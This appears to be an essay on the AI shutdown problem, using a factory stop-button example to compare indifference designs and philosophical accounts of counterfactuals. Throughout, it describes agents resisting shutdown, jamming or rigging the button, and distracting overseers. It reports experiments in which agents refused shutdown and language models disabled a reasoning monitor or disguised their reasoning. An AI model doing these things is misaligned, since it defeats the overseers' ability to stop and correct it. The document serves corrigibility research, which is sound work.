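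In the factory, the lamp lights ten minutes before the overseer presses the button. An agent that took the lamp as a warning could use those minutes to finish a delicate part or stop the machine gently. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* describes an agent that also ignores early warnings. It disregards a hand moving towards the button and switches off only when it sees the press. It will not go out of its way to press the button, but it also will not avoid standing on one left on the floor.

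The same discussion includes a longer game, in which the agent has ten steps and can use each to make a paperclip or to shut down for good. People press the button if it makes eight paperclips. The agent scores one point per paperclip if they never press, and one point per step spent shut down if they do. It could score 7 by making seven paperclips and then shutting down. Instead, it randomizes, shutting down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise working until someone presses the button. It treats the press as a matter of chance, although its own output determines whether the press happens, and it estimates the value of this plan at 50/9, or about 5.6. The true average is 10/9, or about 1.1. When the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button and it scores 0. When it works, someone presses after the eighth paperclip and it scores only 2.

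### Does the broken law cause the harm?

All three failures happen because the agent ignores nearly all the days that actually occur, and on the days it does consider, the button has nothing to do with what the overseer wants. *Translation "counterfactual"* makes the general point that a random event forcing the button down is different from a person pressing it, so the rewards expected after each will generally differ.

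The factory allows a more direct test because a supposition can break a law without separating the press from its causes, and vice versa. In the table, both miracles occur only on days with a fault.

| How the agent supposes the button unpressed | Breaks a law? | Separates the press from the wish? | Value of the ticket | Distracts the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die holds the button up | No | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |
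| A small miracle jams the button's spring | Yes | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |
| A small miracle in the machine keeps the lamp dark | Yes | No | 0 | No |
| The agent conditions on B = 0 in the original model | No | No | 0 | No |

In every row, the bad bet and the distraction occur exactly when the separation does, whether or not the event is lawful. So the diagnosis seems right for these two problems.

Keeping the press tied to its causes, as in the last two rows, does not give the designer a simple cure. An agent that does this skips easy precautions against a fault, and one that conditions on the press may also choose actions for what they indicate rather than what they cause. Separating the press from its causes produces the bad bets, but it also leaves the agent with nothing to gain from influencing the press. A designer who removes the separation needs another source of indifference.

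### Disguising a freak event as a common one

The event's rarity can itself cause harm. An overseer who saw a million-to-one event might conclude that her whole understanding of the factory was wrong and behave unpredictably, or she might dismiss it and try again at once. Either way, the agent would be planning around strange human behaviour.

One repair makes the rare event look the same to people as a common one. In its original form, a signal passes through two stages. The first blocks it 1% of the time, the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε, and people cannot tell which stage blocked it. The agent still cares only about failures at the second stage. When people see that the signal has failed, the probability that the first stage blocked it is about 1 − 100ε, so they act as they would after an ordinary failure.

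In the factory, the designer could make the button stick on 1% of days through an ordinary fault. If the hidden mechanism works once in a million days, an overseer who finds the button stuck will be 99.99% sure that it is the usual fault. A 1% failure rate is also high enough for people to take seriously, so they can agree in advance on what to do.

The repair makes the overseer's reaction predictable, but not harmless to the agent. If she normally cuts the power when the button sticks, the agent still has a reason to distract her. If she promises to leave the power on, the machine will keep running with a real fault on about one day in 500 (0.01 × 0.2). The ticket keeps its value of 0.2 because the lamp still has no connection with the rare event. The method is also unsuitable where a failed signal would itself be disastrous, because it makes that failure more common.

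*Translation "counterfactual"* avoids the rare event by changing how often a press takes effect. Suppose a press switches the agent to another reward, and the agent's action raises the chance of a press from 1/2 to 3/4. The design then lets only two presses in three take effect, so the overall chance of a switch stays at 1/2. The agent's probabilities are accurate, and it gains nothing by influencing the press. But if the factory agent ran the machine so badly that the chance of a press rose from 0.2 to 0.3, a third of the presses would do nothing. The button is therefore least reliable when the agent has given people new reasons to use it.

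### A refusal the agent could really make

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies the supposition to the agent's own response instead of the button. Every action includes a choice to accept or refuse any stop or change of goal that people send through a designated channel. The agent's reward for an action is the predicted value, under its original goal, of doing the same thing while refusing, plus a bonus δ if it accepts. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and cares about no later reward.

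In the factory, the designer would first have to rewire the stop so that the agent could refuse it. With δ = 1, the choices are worth:

| Choice at dawn | Under the original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button, accept a stop | 8 | 11 |
| Jam the button, refuse a stop | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the button, accept a stop | 9 | 10 |

The transformed agent leaves the button alone and accepts the stop. When it plans, it need not assume anything odd about the lamp, the overseer or the button. It assumes that if the lamp lights, the overseer will want to press the button and will press it, and the only difference is that the agent will refuse to stop. This requires neither a miracle nor a freak event. It also corrects the agent's bad bet on the press, since a ticket that pays if the lamp lights and the button stays unpressed is now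 worth 0 to the agent, as it should be. But the agent still values a ticket that pays if the lamp lights and the machine runs all day at 0.2, when the ticket is actually worth 0. The error has moved from whether the button is pressed to whether the machine stops.

The agent has to learn what refusing shutdown would lead to, so Hudson's training method makes it actually refuse some of the time. Early in training, an action marked "accept" takes effect only with some probability, though the agent earns the bonus for choosing it. When no shutdown signal arrives, accepting and refusing have the same results, so the agent learns about both. The drawback is that the agent also becomes able to ignore its stop button. In Hudson's tests in a simple grid world, agents with the same ability but an ordinary goal refused shutdown in 78% and 86% of runs, depending on the layout. Transformed agents accepted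 it in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as possible, because the shutdown signal came only 90% of the time.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by changing their instructions. The models faced programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them. They disabled the monitor in 73% of cases with the original goal and in 1% with the transformed goal. This is weak evidence, because the prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as if they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so it mostly tested whether they followed instructions. The fall in attempts to disguise their reasoning, from about 17% to almost nothing, is more informative, although one model, Kimi-K2.5, had made most of those attempts.

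The method assumes that the agent loses nothing by refusing to stop. That assumption fails if the overseer cuts the power after a refusal. Leaving her alone and refusing is then worth 8, and distracting her and refusing is worth 9. The transformation adds the same bonus to both when the agent accepts, so the agent distracts her. This is close to the intended behaviour, since in the grid world Hudson counts disabling a shutdown signal from an undesignated channel as correct. The designer could also designate the power switch and let the agent refuse that, but she would have to do the same for everything else people might try after a refusal. Hudson also notes that the agent has no reason to avoid blocking a stop if blocking it has no downside, so interfering with the button must always leave the agent at least slightly worse off.

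### Indifference against sensible bets

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that some trouble with bets is unavoidable. It considers two conditions on an agent with utility function U:

- *Sane pure bets.* If two actions make the press equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected U.
- *Weak indifference.* If one action has a higher expected U than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of a press.

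The second condition means the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. The proof uses a war between two countries and a courier who carries bets, but its numbers also fit a factory. Suppose the agent can run its machine noisily, which makes a press 90% likely, or quietly, which makes it 10% likely. It must also bet on whether the press will happen, with a fee of 0.1 for betting on the more likely outcome.

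| Action | Payoff if no press | Payoff if press | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, bet on no press | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Noisy, bet on a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Quiet, bet on a press | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Quiet, bet on no press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

When the machine is noisy, sane betting favours the bet on a press. Weak indifference favours making the same bet with a quiet machine, which yields 0.1 more whether or not the press happens. But when the machine is quiet, sane betting favours the bet on no press, and weak indifference favours making that bet with a noisy machine. The agent's preferences are therefore circular. Similar cases exist for any utility function that does not rate all outcomes the same.

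Laws and causes do not appear in the proof, so it still applies when a rare event replaces the miracle. The proof also shows that the compensated agent of Soares and colleagues would take a bet that gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button and loses a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely.

One reply is that sane betting is not always desirable. Suppose an agent could improve human intelligence through careful studies, or faster with a virus that also makes people love the agent. If nobody would press the button in either case, the first condition requires the agent to use the virus. This is a good reason to limit the condition, but it does not justify buying worthless tickets. Another reply is that an agent should want to be shut down whenever its users want that, rather than be indifferent. The answer in the same discussion is that such an agent would have a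 reason to influence what its users want.

Hudson's agent breaks a different condition depending on the bet. It uses the true odds to judge bets on whether someone will press the shutdown button, so once it has bet against a press, it will use resources to prevent one, which violates weak indifference. If the bet is on whether the machine stops, the agent doesn't care how likely a stop is, but it accepts terrible odds. A designer could forbid the agent to gamble, but ordinary work involves similar choices. The agent bets against a stop when it starts a process that would be expensive to wind down, and bets on one when it does only work that people can safely interrupt. The recommendation accompanying the proof is to look for designs that clearly violate one condition, but only to a limited extent, so that the losses have a known bound.

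## Keeping the laws and letting the past differ

When the overseer has pressed the button, a designer who wants to suppose it unpressed without breaking a law has to suppose a different past. The difference could be obvious, such as a machine in working order and an unlit lamp, or too slight for anyone in the factory to have detected. Philosophers have mostly defended the slight difference, while several designs for indifferent agents rely on the obvious one, usually without presenting it as a view about the past.

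### Two ways to change the past

The obvious difference comes from backtracking, or reasoning from a supposed event back to the different past that would have led to it. Dorr borrows an example from Frank Jackson, in which someone who isn't suicidal stands at a tenth-floor window and says that he would have jumped only if there had been a safety net. The equivalent remark about the factory is that if the overseer had not pressed the button, the lamp would have been dark.

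Dorr's own claim is about the standard reading, on which the lamp stays lit. He thinks that even then, the laws would have held and history would have been different all the way back. This isn't absurd, because the difference would be tiny. Dorr distinguishes holding earlier history exactly fixed from holding it approximately fixed, so that it differs only microscopically. At dawn, a few molecules would have been in slightly different places. The lamp would still have lit at 9:50 and the overseer would still have wanted to stop the machine at 9:55, but at 10:00 a nerve would not have fired. So F = 1, H = 1 and B = 0, as in the world that Lewis's ranking favours, except that no law fails.

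### Can the differences stay small?

Lewis doubted that two lawful worlds like ours could stay nearly alike for long, because small differences tend to grow into large ones. If so, a lawful world where the button isn't pressed on a given day might have to differ visibly from ours over the preceding century.

Dorr replies that the best deterministic theories in physics are continuous, which means that if two worlds start out close enough, they stay as close as we like for any finite period. So there are lawful worlds that nearly match ours until just before ten o'clock. To show that the overseer holds back in some of them, Dorr uses Lewis's own observation that small differences grow quickly, so that worlds almost identical at one moment are very different a few seconds later. Nearly the same past can therefore lead to many futures. For example, for each number on a roulette wheel, there are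 worlds that nearly match ours until the wheel spins and in which the ball lands on that number. Dorr expects the same of nerve cells, since scientists successfully model their firing as a chance process.

The second step relies on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given a system's present large-scale state, its large-scale future is almost independent of its large-scale past. If this is right, a familiar past does not rule out an unusual future. Dorr doesn't expect a proof soon, but he points to the success of equations that physicists derive from a similar assumption. His argument seems good enough for the case of a finger on a button, because he needs only one suitable world and the conjecture implies that there are many.

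Counterfactuals about heavy objects are harder to handle. If everyone in the presidential line of succession was in Washington yesterday, it seems true that a large comet strike on the city would have left the United States without a president. But no comet was close enough for a last-minute microscopic change to send it into the city. For a comet to hit without breaking the laws of nature, its path must have differed for weeks or years, so astronomers would have seen it coming and officials would have evacuated the city. Dorr allows two responses. We can accept that the conditional is false and that our usual reasoning fails in such cases. Or we can hold fixed only the Earth's history and suppose that freak arrangements of air molecules kept the comet's light out of every telescope. The second response keeps the laws but makes the supposed past as contrived as any miracle.

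### The case against miracles

So far this shows only that we lose little by giving up an exactly matching past. Dorr also argues that giving up the laws has worse consequences than Lewis's followers realised. Suppose Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law that is in fact true. In a public debate, Nancy maintains that the law has isolated exceptions. If the past would have been exactly the same whatever happened at the debate, then any change to the debate would have required an exception to Frank's law. So if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern, Frank would have spent his whole career defending a false law.

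A defender of miracles could try to construct a parallel case against Dorr, about someone whose career depends on a claim about the past. Dorr offers one himself, in which Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the law, entail that there is no glass on this lectern today. On his view, if there had been a glass of water on the lectern, her career would have been a mistake. That is much easier to accept, because she chose a claim about that lectern. Nobody could build a career on a direct description of the early universe that settled where a glass would be, since it would have to give vast numbers of distances to an absurd number of decimal places. By contrast, deterministic laws, if there are any, are probably simple enough to believe and defend.

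This contrast is the best part of Dorr's case because it explains why a miracle can affect something people care about while a microscopic change in the past almost never does. Dorr extends the argument to regret. If Frank values being right above everything else and believes the past would have been the same whatever he did, he never has to regret a foolish act, because without it his career would have been a mistake.

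The same belief distorts decisions. Suppose Frank chooses whatever he expects would turn out best if he did it. He will favour the action he already expects to perform, since any other would have required an exception to his law. If Frank convinces Nancy that he is right, she will favour whatever she least expects to do, because she would like her career not to have been a mistake. As soon as she becomes confident of choosing one option, the other will look better to her.

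Arif Ahmed's case of Alice, which Dorr also uses, is simpler. Alice is nearly certain that a deterministic law is true. She must affirm it or deny it, and wants only to speak truly. Suppose the past would have been the same whichever she did. If the law is true and she affirms it, she speaks truly, but she would also have spoken truly by denying it, because her denial would have required an exception to the law. If the law is false, she speaks truly only by denying it. So on this assumption she should deny the law, even though she is nearly certain it is true.

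The factory agent is scored on its output, not on whether a physical law is true, so planning with Lewis's miracles would not mislead it in this way. An agent that did physics research or bet on physical theories could be misled.

### Influence over the past

On Dorr's account, if the overseer had held back, some molecules would have been elsewhere a million years ago, which may seem to give her influence over the distant past. Dorr answers that Lewis's account has a smaller version of the same problem, since its short transition makes the moments before ten o'clock depend on what happens at ten. Avoiding this dependence requires holding history exactly fixed up to the supposed event and then allowing a miracle of any size. On that view, if Dorr had started driving at noon, he would have moved instantly from his kitchen to his car.

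Adding further miracles to hide the sudden change does not help. If someone had been filming in the kitchen, these miracles would have altered the recording to show an empty room at 11:59. What the recording shows would then depend on whether he set off at noon, although his staying at home did not cause the recording to show him there a minute earlier. Both resulted from his earlier decision not to go. Dorr concludes that one event can depend counterfactually on another without being caused by it. This seems right, and it removes most of the objection.

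He accepts that his view has some strange results. Suppose the universe began perfectly mirror-symmetric and its laws treat left and right alike. Then if the overseer had held back, her mirror twin far away would have held back too, even though neither affects the other.

Another objection is that large events in remote history will depend on trivial ones. Dorr accepts this objection to the view of David Albert and Barry Loewer, who also keep the laws. They hold fixed only the present large-scale state of the world and, roughly, the large-scale state in which the universe began. Suppose that Atlantis existed but left no large-scale trace. On their view, it is probable that if you had raised your arm just now, Atlantis would never have existed, because nothing they hold fixed records it. Dorr avoids this result by holding fixed the whole approximate course of history up to some time. Doing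 so builds a direction of time into his account, which Albert and Loewer wanted to avoid.

In a conversation, context supplies the time until which history is held approximately fixed, but a designer would have to choose that time for her agent. If she chooses 9:58, the lamp is lit. If she chooses 9:45, the microscopic differences have five minutes to affect whether the lamp lights, and Dorr's principle does not settle whether it does.

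With the later time, the agent behaves just as it would with a small miracle in the overseer's finger. After seeing the lamp, it takes the precaution against a fault. At dawn, it still values a ticket on "lamp lit, button unpressed" at 0.2 and still distracts an overseer who might cut the power. The equation B := H fails in its model whether the nerve misfires lawfully or by a miracle. Dorr's account therefore removes the broken law without changing the agent's choices. Those choices would change only if the agent supposed a past that differed in something its model records.

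### Conditioning on an unpressed button

An agent can do this by conditioning on B = 0, which leaves only days with a dark lamp, so it values the ticket at 0 and does not distract the overseer. If it leaves her alone and she does not press the button, there was no fault, so she has no reason to cut the power and the day is worth 10. Distracting her lowers that to 9.

At dawn, conditioning and backtracking give the same picture, but they differ once the lamp is lit. Someone who backtracks can still say that without a press, the lamp would have been dark. An agent that conditions must keep what it has observed, and its model contains no days with a lit lamp and an unpressed button, so calculating the conditional probability would mean dividing zero by zero. Conditioning therefore works only for plans the agent makes before the warning.

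### Compensating the agent for a press

Utility indifference makes the agent's average utility the same whether a chance event X comes out as 0 or 1. To calculate the correction, Armstrong groups together all possible worlds with the same history up to X. In each group, he leaves the utility u unchanged where X = 0. Where X = 1, he replaces it with

u − (average u in the group when X = 1) + (average u in the group when X = 0)

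He proves that an agent unable to tell some groups apart can pool them without upsetting the balance. The proof assumes that X has the same probability in every group, as the outcome of a quantum measurement could. For such an event, conditioning on X = 0 reveals nothing about the past and gives the same result as setting X to 0 by intervention.

A press of the button is different, because it depends on the lamp. Soares and colleagues nevertheless pool all the days that follow the same first action a. Their agent's utility is U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> + f(a) if somebody does, where

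f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press; a]

The first term is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. If the agent leaves the button alone in the factory, f = 10 − 0 = 10, and its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 + 10) = 10. Jamming the button has an expected utility of 9. In general, the expected utility of an action is E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a]. The agent's compensation on a day with a fault is therefore calculated from the utility it expects on days when the machine is sound.

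The cancelling term f also removes the agent's incentive to prepare for a press. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and could make the machinery halt when someone presses the button. If it leaves this out, a press leads to a much worse result under U<sub>S</sub>, but f rises by exactly as much as U<sub>S</sub> falls. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up even the smallest amount of U<sub>N</sub> to keep the machinery stoppable.

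The interventional version of the bonus replaces E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press; a] with E[U<sub>N</sub> | do(B=0); a]. *Human Control* presents the conditional design alongside causal indifference, which intervenes on the human's request. The guarantee for the conditional design assumes that a request to stop and a request to continue are both possible under every policy, since otherwise one of the averages is undefined. Causal indifference doesn't need this assumption. Its guarantee is also stronger, because the conditional design's guarantee covers only requests that people actually make.

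### Managing the news

Conditioning on no press also rewards the agent for controlling which days end in a press. In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Conditional on no press, the coin must then have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10, even though the arm doesn't change the coin's odds.

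We can use the factory to compare this approach with intervention. Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1 and adds 10 to the value of any day on which the machine runs. For 1 unit, the agent can rig the button so that it goes down exactly when the ticket loses.

| Action | Given B = 0 | Under do(B=0) | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 |
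| Rig the button | 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 | 10 + 1 − 1 = 10 | 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 |

The agent that conditions on B=0 rigs the button and gets itself stopped nine days in ten. Rigging makes an unpressed button a sign of a winning ticket, but doesn't make the ticket more likely to win. Under do(B=0), the button carries no information about the ticket, so rigging it gains the agent nothing and loses it 1.

Larger versions could be dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button could commit to doing damage after any disappointment, so that people would press it. If the agent expected people to stop it after news it considered very good, it would have a reason to change those people.

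Putting do(B=0) into the bonus does not by itself stop this. Suppose rigging lowers the day's value by 0.5. Under the intervention, a rigged day is worth 10 + 1 − 0.5 = 10.5, so the agent receives a bonus of 10.5 after a press. It then expects 0.1 × 19.5 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 11.4 from rigging, compared with 11 from leaving the button alone. The agent gains because it keeps the full value of a winning ticket but is compensated for a losing one at the value of an average ticket.

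The remedy is to calculate the bonus just before the press, when the ticket has already lost. The bonus is then 9.5, and rigging is worth 0.1 × 19.5 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 10.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. This returns to Armstrong's original method of comparing only worlds with the same history. But with the button rigged, a losing ticket always leads to a press, so the 9.5 can't be calculated by conditioning, because there are no unpressed days with the same history to average. It can be calculated with an intervention, which breaks the equation linking the ticket to the button and, in this case at least, protects the designer against rigging.

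### Two repairs and what they leave unsolved

AI safety researchers have looked for repairs that avoid supposing that the button is set from outside. They use a lottery case in which people will later choose which of two goals, u or v, the agent is to maximise. Each choice is equally likely. The agent's ticket wins with probability 0.1, and if it wins, the agent can raise the chosen goal to 1. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. If nothing interferes with the choice, the expected value is 0.1 if people choose u and 0.55 if they choose v, so the agent expects 0.325 overall.

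If the agent arranges for people to choose u exactly when the ticket wins, u is worth 1 whenever they choose it. If compensation brings v up to the value of u, the agent expects 1. If compensation instead keeps the original even weights on the two goals, the agent expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Either way, it has a strong incentive to rig the choice.

#### Keeping the overall chance of a stop

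One such repair is the translation counterfactual, which lets only some presses take effect so that the overall chance of a stop stays the same. If the factory agent rigs the button to go down whenever its ticket loses, the chance of a press rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so only two presses in nine take effect.

This greatly reduces the incentive to manage the news but does not remove it. All the stops now fall on days with a losing ticket, when the agent has less to lose. Before subtracting what it gives up to do the rigging, the agent expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 9, compared with 8.8 if it leaves the button alone. It will therefore give up as much as 0.2 to do the rigging. The design keeps the number of stops constant and lets the agent influence when they happen.

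#### Asking what people would have chosen

Another approach makes the agent's goal depend on something it cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that is meant to hand out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serve drinks. It earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives wristbands to everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke change the reward to depend on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot can then no longer gain by handing out extra wristbands, and it gives them only to people it believes to be adults.

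Stratified indifference applies a similar idea to the lottery. It sorts the possible days by what people would have chosen if the agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. A day on which they would have chosen u counts as a u-day whatever the agent does, and likewise for v. If the agent rigs the choice and the ticket wins on a v-day, people choose u, the agent spends the prize on u, and v stays at 0.5 instead of rising to 1. Rigging is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.325 the agent gets by not rigging.

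The method does not penalise real improvements. Suppose an action raised u to 1 every day and left v at 0.5, while something unrelated made people less likely to choose u. The agent would value the action at 0.75, because u would be worth 1 on all the u-days.

In the factory, the default is to leave the button alone. Days when the lamp is dark count as working days, and days when it is lit count as stopping days. Each kind of day has a different past consistent with the laws, so sorting them requires no miracle. Rigging the button would stop the machine on most working days, so the agent has no reason to do it.

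The weakness is that the agent cares about what people would have chosen, not what they do choose. It wants to find out whether the overseer would have pressed the button, but it doesn't particularly want to keep the button working. Suppose that on a day when the lamp is dark, the agent starts running the machine dangerously, so the overseer presses the button. She would not have pressed it if the agent had done nothing unusual, so the day still counts as a working day, and the agent has reason to ignore her if it can. Armstrong and O'Rourke see the same limit in their wristband method, which they consider unsuitable where people need actual control over the agent. Stratified indifference is also unstable under self-modification, so the agent may prefer to change its own goals unless the designer adds compensation again.

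### How little it takes to upset indifference

A perfectly compensated agent, like Holtman's, has no reason to keep the button working. If the factory agent could sell the parts of the jammed button for 1.1, jamming it would be worth 10.1, while leaving it alone would be worth 10.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of an agent that learns what a person values from her instructions. There is a 10% chance that its reward function contains a sign error. In half of those cases, the error leads to a loss of 50 unless the person can shut the agent down, which reduces her average result by 2.5, more than the 2 she can gain at best. If the agent must pass through a state in which it has to obey a shutdown order, she can expect 0.9. But suppose the agent can take a detour around that state, and its reward for shutting down equals what it would expect to get by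 continuing from there. The agent then accepts shutdown if the detour would slightly lower its reward. If the detour would slightly raise its reward, perhaps because the agent can put the button's parts to another use, it takes the detour, and no strategy gives the person a positive result.

One could also compensate the agent for whatever it would gain by avoiding the button. Carey objects that an agent kept exactly indifferent often has no preferred action. Letting the human break ties would defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent, because the agent would be indifferent, and have to ask for instructions, whenever its actions could change the chance of a shutdown.

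The compensation is just as fragile. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its own correction. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent keeps a small fraction ε of it and loses something if it deletes the correction. The agent is then no longer exactly indifferent to the change of goal, so the designer has to choose an ε large enough to protect the correction but too small to make manipulating anyone worthwhile.

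## Describing only part of the world

The argument that the agent has no consistent day to plan in starts from the exact state of the whole world at dawn. No agent has a model that detailed, and people don't use one to reason about buttons and overseers either. If the imagined day can start at ten o'clock, or leave out the molecules, the agent might be able to suppose that the button isn't pressed without breaking a law of nature or inventing a different past.

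### Changing one moment and running the laws forward

Maudlin (2007), in *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, builds the supposed situation instead of looking for it among possible worlds. One of his examples is the claim that the Hiroshima bomb would not have exploded if it had contained titanium instead of uranium. His procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a moment, here about when the bomb left the plane, and take the physical state of the world at that moment. (In relativity, which has no universal "now", he uses a Cauchy surface, which every complete slower-than-light path crosses exactly once.)
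2. Change the state as the antecedent directs, putting titanium where the uranium was, and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the laws of nature generate what follows.

If the laws are deterministic and there is only one way to carry out the first two steps, the counterfactual is either true or false. If there are several ways, it is true when its consequent holds in every resulting history and false when it holds in none. When the consequent holds in only some of them, the counterfactual is indeterminate, though Lewis would call it false.

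Maudlin treats a counterfactual's antecedent as a command to alter a state. "If Laurel had weighed the same as Hardy" is an instruction to fatten Laurel, and the pair would then weigh over 500 pounds. "If Hardy had weighed the same as Laurel" is an instruction to slim Hardy down, and the pair would then weigh under 400. "If Laurel and Hardy had weighed the same" doesn't specify which man's weight to change, so it gives no definite total.

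"If the overseer had not pressed the button at ten" is vague in the same way. We could carry it out by lifting her finger, altering her brain so she no longer wants to press, or jamming the button's spring. If we lift her finger, she presses a second later and the agent stops, but if we change her mind, the agent works all day, so it is indeterminate whether the agent would have finished the day's work. A designer can fix this by making the command more specific, for example "jam the spring at ten and leave the overseer as she is".

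When we make the change can matter too. In another of Maudlin's cases, a sniper shoots Tom, a politician, who is standing two metres north of Sue. Suppose Sue had been standing two metres further north. If we move her there while the bullet is in flight, it hits her. If we move her earlier, the sniper sees that he is no longer aiming at Tom and corrects his aim. Similarly, suppose the button had been a hand's breadth further left. If we move it while the overseer's finger is already coming down, she misses it and the machine keeps running. If we move it a minute earlier, she sees where it is and presses it. An agent that always made the change at the last moment would overestimate how much a misplaced button would hinder the overseer.

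When the laws involve chance, the third step produces many histories. Maudlin narrows them down by tracing what the change "infects". A chance process keeps its actual outcome unless the change reaches it, in which case it could turn out differently. So if the agent's lottery ticket lost in a draw in another town that the button could not have affected, the ticket would still have lost.

### What becomes of the morning

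A state changed at ten o'clock does not come with a morning attached. There are several ways to supply one.

The first option is to run the laws backwards from the changed state. This breaks no law, but Elga's egg example suggests that the resulting morning in the factory would be unrecognisably different from the actual one.

Maudlin thinks people instead look for earlier states that would lead to the changed one under the laws. If a titanium bomb were on the plane, the obvious explanation would be that someone had loaded it earlier. Similarly, if the button were up at ten, the obvious explanation would be that the lamp had stayed dark, and inferring this from the button's position is backtracking.

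We could also keep the actual morning and join it to the changed state, but under determinism this breaks a law of nature. Maudlin accepts that carrying out the command often requires such violations. For instance, we imagine a bullet being deflected without supposing any physical cause. Unlike Lewis, who tolerates a miracle because it is small, Maudlin tolerates it because the antecedent calls for it.

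A planning agent may not need to represent the morning. It ranks its options by what happens after ten, which the changed state and the laws determine. A lit lamp, an overseer who wants to press and a seized spring can coexist at one moment without violating any law of how states develop. A law is violated only if the agent adds the actual morning as that state's past.

The missing morning does cause trouble if people in the supposed day remember the real one. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of adding a cloud to the sky. People who see it appear will be alarmed, although we meant to suppose only the cloud. Similarly, if we move the overseer's hand from the button to her side at ten, she will remember that she was moving to press it. An agent that predicted her afternoon from this state would plan for her to be badly frightened. Supposing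 that the spring seizes avoids this problem because she cannot see the spring.

### Forks in a coarser history

List keeps the past but describes it in less detail. For him, a history is a sequence of states, one for each time, and we can describe the states in terms of particles or in terms of people and machines. The physical state fixes the higher-level one, but many different physical states can produce the same higher-level state. Suppose the laws allow these two physical histories, where each letter with a number stands for a complete physical state:

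| | 9:50 | 9:55 | 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First history, in physical terms | a1 | a2 | a3 |
| First history, in terms of people and machines | lamp lit | wish to stop | press |
| Second history, in physical terms | b1 | b2 | b3 |
| Second history, in terms of people and machines | lamp lit | wish to stop | no press |

The physics is deterministic, because a1 always leads to a3 and b1 always leads to b3. But at the higher level, the same lit lamp and wish can lead to a press or no press.

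To evaluate a counterfactual about people and machines, List goes back through the higher-level history to a fork from which the antecedent could have come true, then checks whether the consequent holds on the branches where the antecedent does come true. The past is the same up to the fork, and the higher-level laws hold throughout. List doesn't require the fork to be the latest one, which avoids the problem with Pollock's coat, but the designer then needs another way to choose between forks.

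List argues that our best theories of mutation, weather and human choice represent their subjects as indeterministic, and that it would be unsystematic to take indeterminism seriously only in physics. This is his reply to the objection that the forks merely reflect our ignorance of the particles.

List also considers the objection that his account brings in backtracking "through the backdoor", because the states a1 and b1 differ, and so do all the physical states before them, as on Dorr's account. He admits the resemblance but says that a question about the overseer belongs to the higher level, where nothing differs before the fork. On his view, a sentence that mixes levels, such as "if she had not pressed, some molecules at dawn would have been elsewhere", has no truth value.

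Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, asks for a closer connection between the levels. If fundamental physics explains why the higher-level sciences succeed, there must be a way to specify which physical conditions hold when a higher-level counterfactual is true. List's definitions supply part of this connection, because a higher-level history counts as possible only if some lawful physical history produces it. His fork at ten o'clock therefore exists only if there is a lawful physical history with a lit lamp, a wish to stop and no press, and Dorr argued that there is such a history. The two accounts give the same answer, for the same reason, to the narrow question of whether the supposed day breaks a physical law.

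Surprisingly, List's rule, applied to the agent's own model, would make the agent skip the precaution that gives up 1 unit to save 4, even though it has seen the lamp. Suppose the agent has left the button alone. If we treat H := F and B := H as the laws of this level, the only fork is at the lamp, since its state determines everything later. To suppose no press, we then have to rewind to before 9:50 and take the branch where the lamp stays dark.

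A designer can add a later fork by making the model less strict, for example by assuming that an overseer who wants to press fails to do so 1% of the time. When the lamp is lit, the agent can then suppose that this is one of those failures, keep the lamp lit and take the precaution without violating any equation. It can also condition on an unpressed button after seeing the lamp, which previously meant dividing zero by zero. But if the agent conditions at dawn, it is still far too confident that the machine is sound. It now puts the chance of a fault given no press at 0.002/0.802, or about 0.0025, when the actual chance is 0.2.

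### The models of a theory as worlds

Lewis's account requires someone who reasons with a physical theory to consult worlds that the theory forbids. Fletcher (2019) objects to this requirement in *Counterfactual Reasoning within Physical Theories*. He replaces possible worlds with the theory's models, which are the situations it allows, and ranks them by the properties relevant to the question. One model is at least as similar to the actual situation as another if it is at least as close in every relevant property. Roughly, a property is relevant if at least one of its values rules out an answer to the question among the models where the antecedent holds.

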